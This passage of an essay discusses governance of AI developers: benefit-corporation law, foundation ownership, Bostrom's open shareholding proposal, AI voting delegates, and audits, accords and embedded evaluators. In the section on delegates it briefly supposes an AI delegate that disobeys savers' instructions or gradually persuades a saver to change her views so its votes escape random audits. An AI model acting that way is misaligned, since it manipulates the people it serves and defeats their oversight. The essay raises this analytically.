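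Both companies have weak legal duties to the public. In Delaware, only shareholders with at least 2 per cent or $2 million of the shares can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and courts usually defer to the directors on how to balance competing interests. People whose town is harmed by the company's AI cannot sue under this law on that basis alone, though they may have a claim under other laws.

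Research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe, gives some reason for more hope than the Harvard chapter offers. The chapter cites studies by Hansmann and Thomsen that found these companies do relatively well financially. Some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to help the foundation stay independent, and so does a strong sense among its directors that they are the company's owners. According to the Harvard chapter, Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to develop this sense in one-year terms, and two of the original five had left without being replaced when it was written. Foundations do sometimes use their power. In late 2025, the chairman and six other directors of the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk left after a dispute with its controlling foundation. But that dispute was about the board of a company that was losing ground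 to a competitor, and the foundation was not asking anyone to give up profits.

### Would it help if everyone could buy shares?

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) proposes using ordinary shareholding to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. One or more companies would develop it and sell shares to people and governments all over the world. The companies would have stronger boards than usual and legal protection against seizure, and their home governments would regulate them. Bostrom is not highly confident in this view and mainly wants people to compare it with other plans, such as a national project like the one that built the atomic bomb.

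His first reason is that property law is old and tested. In the United States, the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, including foreign-owned shares, whereas Congress can override a treaty with a later law. Britain helped develop the atomic bomb under an agreement that promised full cooperation after the war, but Congress cut it off from the technology in 1946. His second reason is that powerful people and rival countries that own shares have less reason to seize the company, sabotage it or race against it. His third is that the plan is close to what already exists, so governments could adopt it quickly.

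Bostrom also argues that open shareholding would be fairer than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share something equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so even a project that served all of them equally would score

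1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

He estimates that share ownership worldwide scores between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly less unequal but still extremely so. Taxing the profits would spread the money further.

This argument is reasonable for income, but Bostrom also applies it to influence, where it is much weaker. In his example, a company has shares with one, ten and a thousand votes, and founders and other important parties might receive the thousand-vote shares. Suppose there are 900 million one-vote shares, 90 million ten-vote shares and 10 million thousand-vote shares. The holders of the thousand-vote shares own 1 per cent of the company and have a right to 1 per cent of the profits, but they have 10 billion of the 11.8 billion votes, or about 85 per cent. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread too, but AT&T's were in 1929, and its managers still chose the board.

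He accepts that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street hold many of the votes, and compares this to a democracy in which citizens let representatives decide for them. The comparison makes the funds seem more democratic than they are. Citizens have one vote each, however rich they are, and can dismiss their representatives, whereas savers count in proportion to their money and have no vote on who runs BlackRock.

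A LessWrong commenter on Bostrom's paper had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at $1 billion. By August 2025, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a $170 billion valuation, so the investment might have been very profitable. But the commenter recalled that such investors would have had no votes, because their money would have been pooled in a fund whose manager held the voting rights.

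One of several other objections to the proposal comes from the computer engineer Wei Dai, who says it would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of a catastrophe (summarised in Algon, 2025, *Open Global Investment*). Bostrom replies that society doesn't usually confiscate money that people made under the existing rules, and that moral blame may be a better response. He would allow higher taxes on enormous fortunes, such as an extra 10 per cent on incomes above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100 per cent.

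Another critic objected that insiders can use a company to serve themselves, for example by training an AI to favour their own politics. Bostrom answers that officials and the heads of charities misuse their positions too. He adds that under his plan both the company and the government would have to approve a system, so either could stop a dangerous one, while a government project needs only the government's approval. Others doubted that China would respect foreign investors' rights. He accepts that this makes the plan less likely to happen there, but not that the plan would be worse if it did.

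The two vetoes are an advantage, but neither belongs to the shareholders. Algon compares the proposal with several alternatives in a table based partly on Algon's own judgement. The table lists investors among those who share in the benefits and control, but the people who control the project are the host government and the leaders of the AI companies. That seems right. Wide shareholding would spread the income from AI, and might make war or theft less tempting, without letting most shareholders decide what the AI does.

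It could even reduce people's control as citizens. To reassure investors, Bostrom suggests that governments promise not to impose punitive taxes, that companies put data centres in several countries, and perhaps that foreign governments hold digital keys that together could shut the data centres down. He still wants the host government to be able to ban unsafe products. But a regulator who delays a product for a year may cost shareholders as much as a heavy tax, and shareholders could use the same promises and defences to resist both.

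### Delegates for people who have no time to vote

Bostrom hopes that governments, charities and religious organisations would buy shares for people too poor to buy their own, and let those people decide democratically how to use the votes. Suppose a charity bought $1 billion of shares in a $1 trillion AI company for the roughly 20 million people of Malawi. Each person's stake would be worth $50, and together they would have 0.1 per cent of the votes. The shares would be a welcome source of income if the company grew a hundredfold, but Malawians' votes would hardly ever decide what the company did.

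Users of AI have an even more basic problem, because they have no votes to pool. A fund can cast the votes that come with its shares, but an account at an AI company comes with no vote, even if a hundred million people have one. Users can still give advice. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, and then trained a model on the result. It was a serious attempt to find out what people wanted, but Anthropic decided whether to run it and what to do with the answers.

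If people did have votes, AI delegates might use them better than funds do. A delegate could ask the teacher and the retired engineer who disagree about Exxon what matters most to them, then vote each person's shares accordingly. If the teacher cares a lot about emissions and little about executive pay, and another saver has the opposite priorities, their delegates could agree to support both proposals.

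But each delegate is another agent that somebody has to watch. Kolt describes a negotiation in which AI agents from the same company act for both the buyer and the seller, and asks how the company should handle it. The same question would come up constantly with delegates, and it would be most pressing when they voted on the policies of the company that built them.

Savers could share the work of checking whether a delegate follows their instructions. A fund could use everyone's savings to pay people chosen at random to examine the delegate's votes. If the delegate had gone against its instructions in 1 per cent of cases, examining 500 votes would give the checkers about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such vote. The method works only if savers' instructions are clear enough to show when a vote broke them, and if the fund can switch to a different delegate afterwards. It would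 not catch a delegate that had gradually persuaded a saver to change her views on climate change, because its votes would match her new instructions.

### Audits, an accord and evaluators on the inside

Shareholders' remedies became much stronger once governments put penalties behind them. Illinois has begun to do this for AI with SB 315, which requires annual audits starting in 2028. Unlike a company's promise, a state law can penalize a developer for skipping an audit or lying to an auditor. State officials are best placed to act on a bad report, followed by the developer's directors. Users and voters can act only on what the state or the company publishes.

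An annual audit is also slow. A developer that releases a model every two months will release six between audits, so auditors may have to examine how the company makes decisions instead of approving each model. Financial auditors do much the same when they test a company's controls and check only a sample of its payments. But the harm from a dangerous model released eleven months before an audit may be irreversible, unlike an error in last year's reported profits.

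The White House accord of September 2026 covers more companies but is less binding. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The committee could order changes if the auditor found a problem, but nobody can sue to force it to. Its members would have about as much power as OpenAI's directors had in 2023, and some of the same reasons to hesitate to use it.

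Voluntary rules can sometimes be enforced. The New York Stock Exchange pressed companies to publish accounts before Congress required it, and could refuse to list those that didn't. The accord has no such penalty. The government might create one, for example by refusing to buy from a company that ignored its auditor. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, might also act if a company misled customers about keeping its promises. Both measures would depend on the administration being willing to use these powers against companies it had praised for signing.

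The developers' pledges on outside evaluators could reveal problems sooner, because an evaluator who sees a model during development can object before anyone outside the company has used it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having independent evaluators work inside it, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

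Bostrom mentions that in the American defence industry, a government agency already places its own employees at contractors' factories to monitor production and quality. They answer to the buyer, which can refuse to accept a faulty aircraft. An evaluator at an AI developer would usually answer to nobody with that power. She could warn the developer's managers and perhaps its board, but the developer would set the terms on whether she could also warn a regulator or the public, and whether it could remove her for doing so.

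Legislators could require AI evaluators to report serious dangers and protect them from dismissal when they do. They would also have to name an official who could delay a release. If the official ignored a warning that later became public, citizens could vote against the government that appointed the official, though people in other countries could not.
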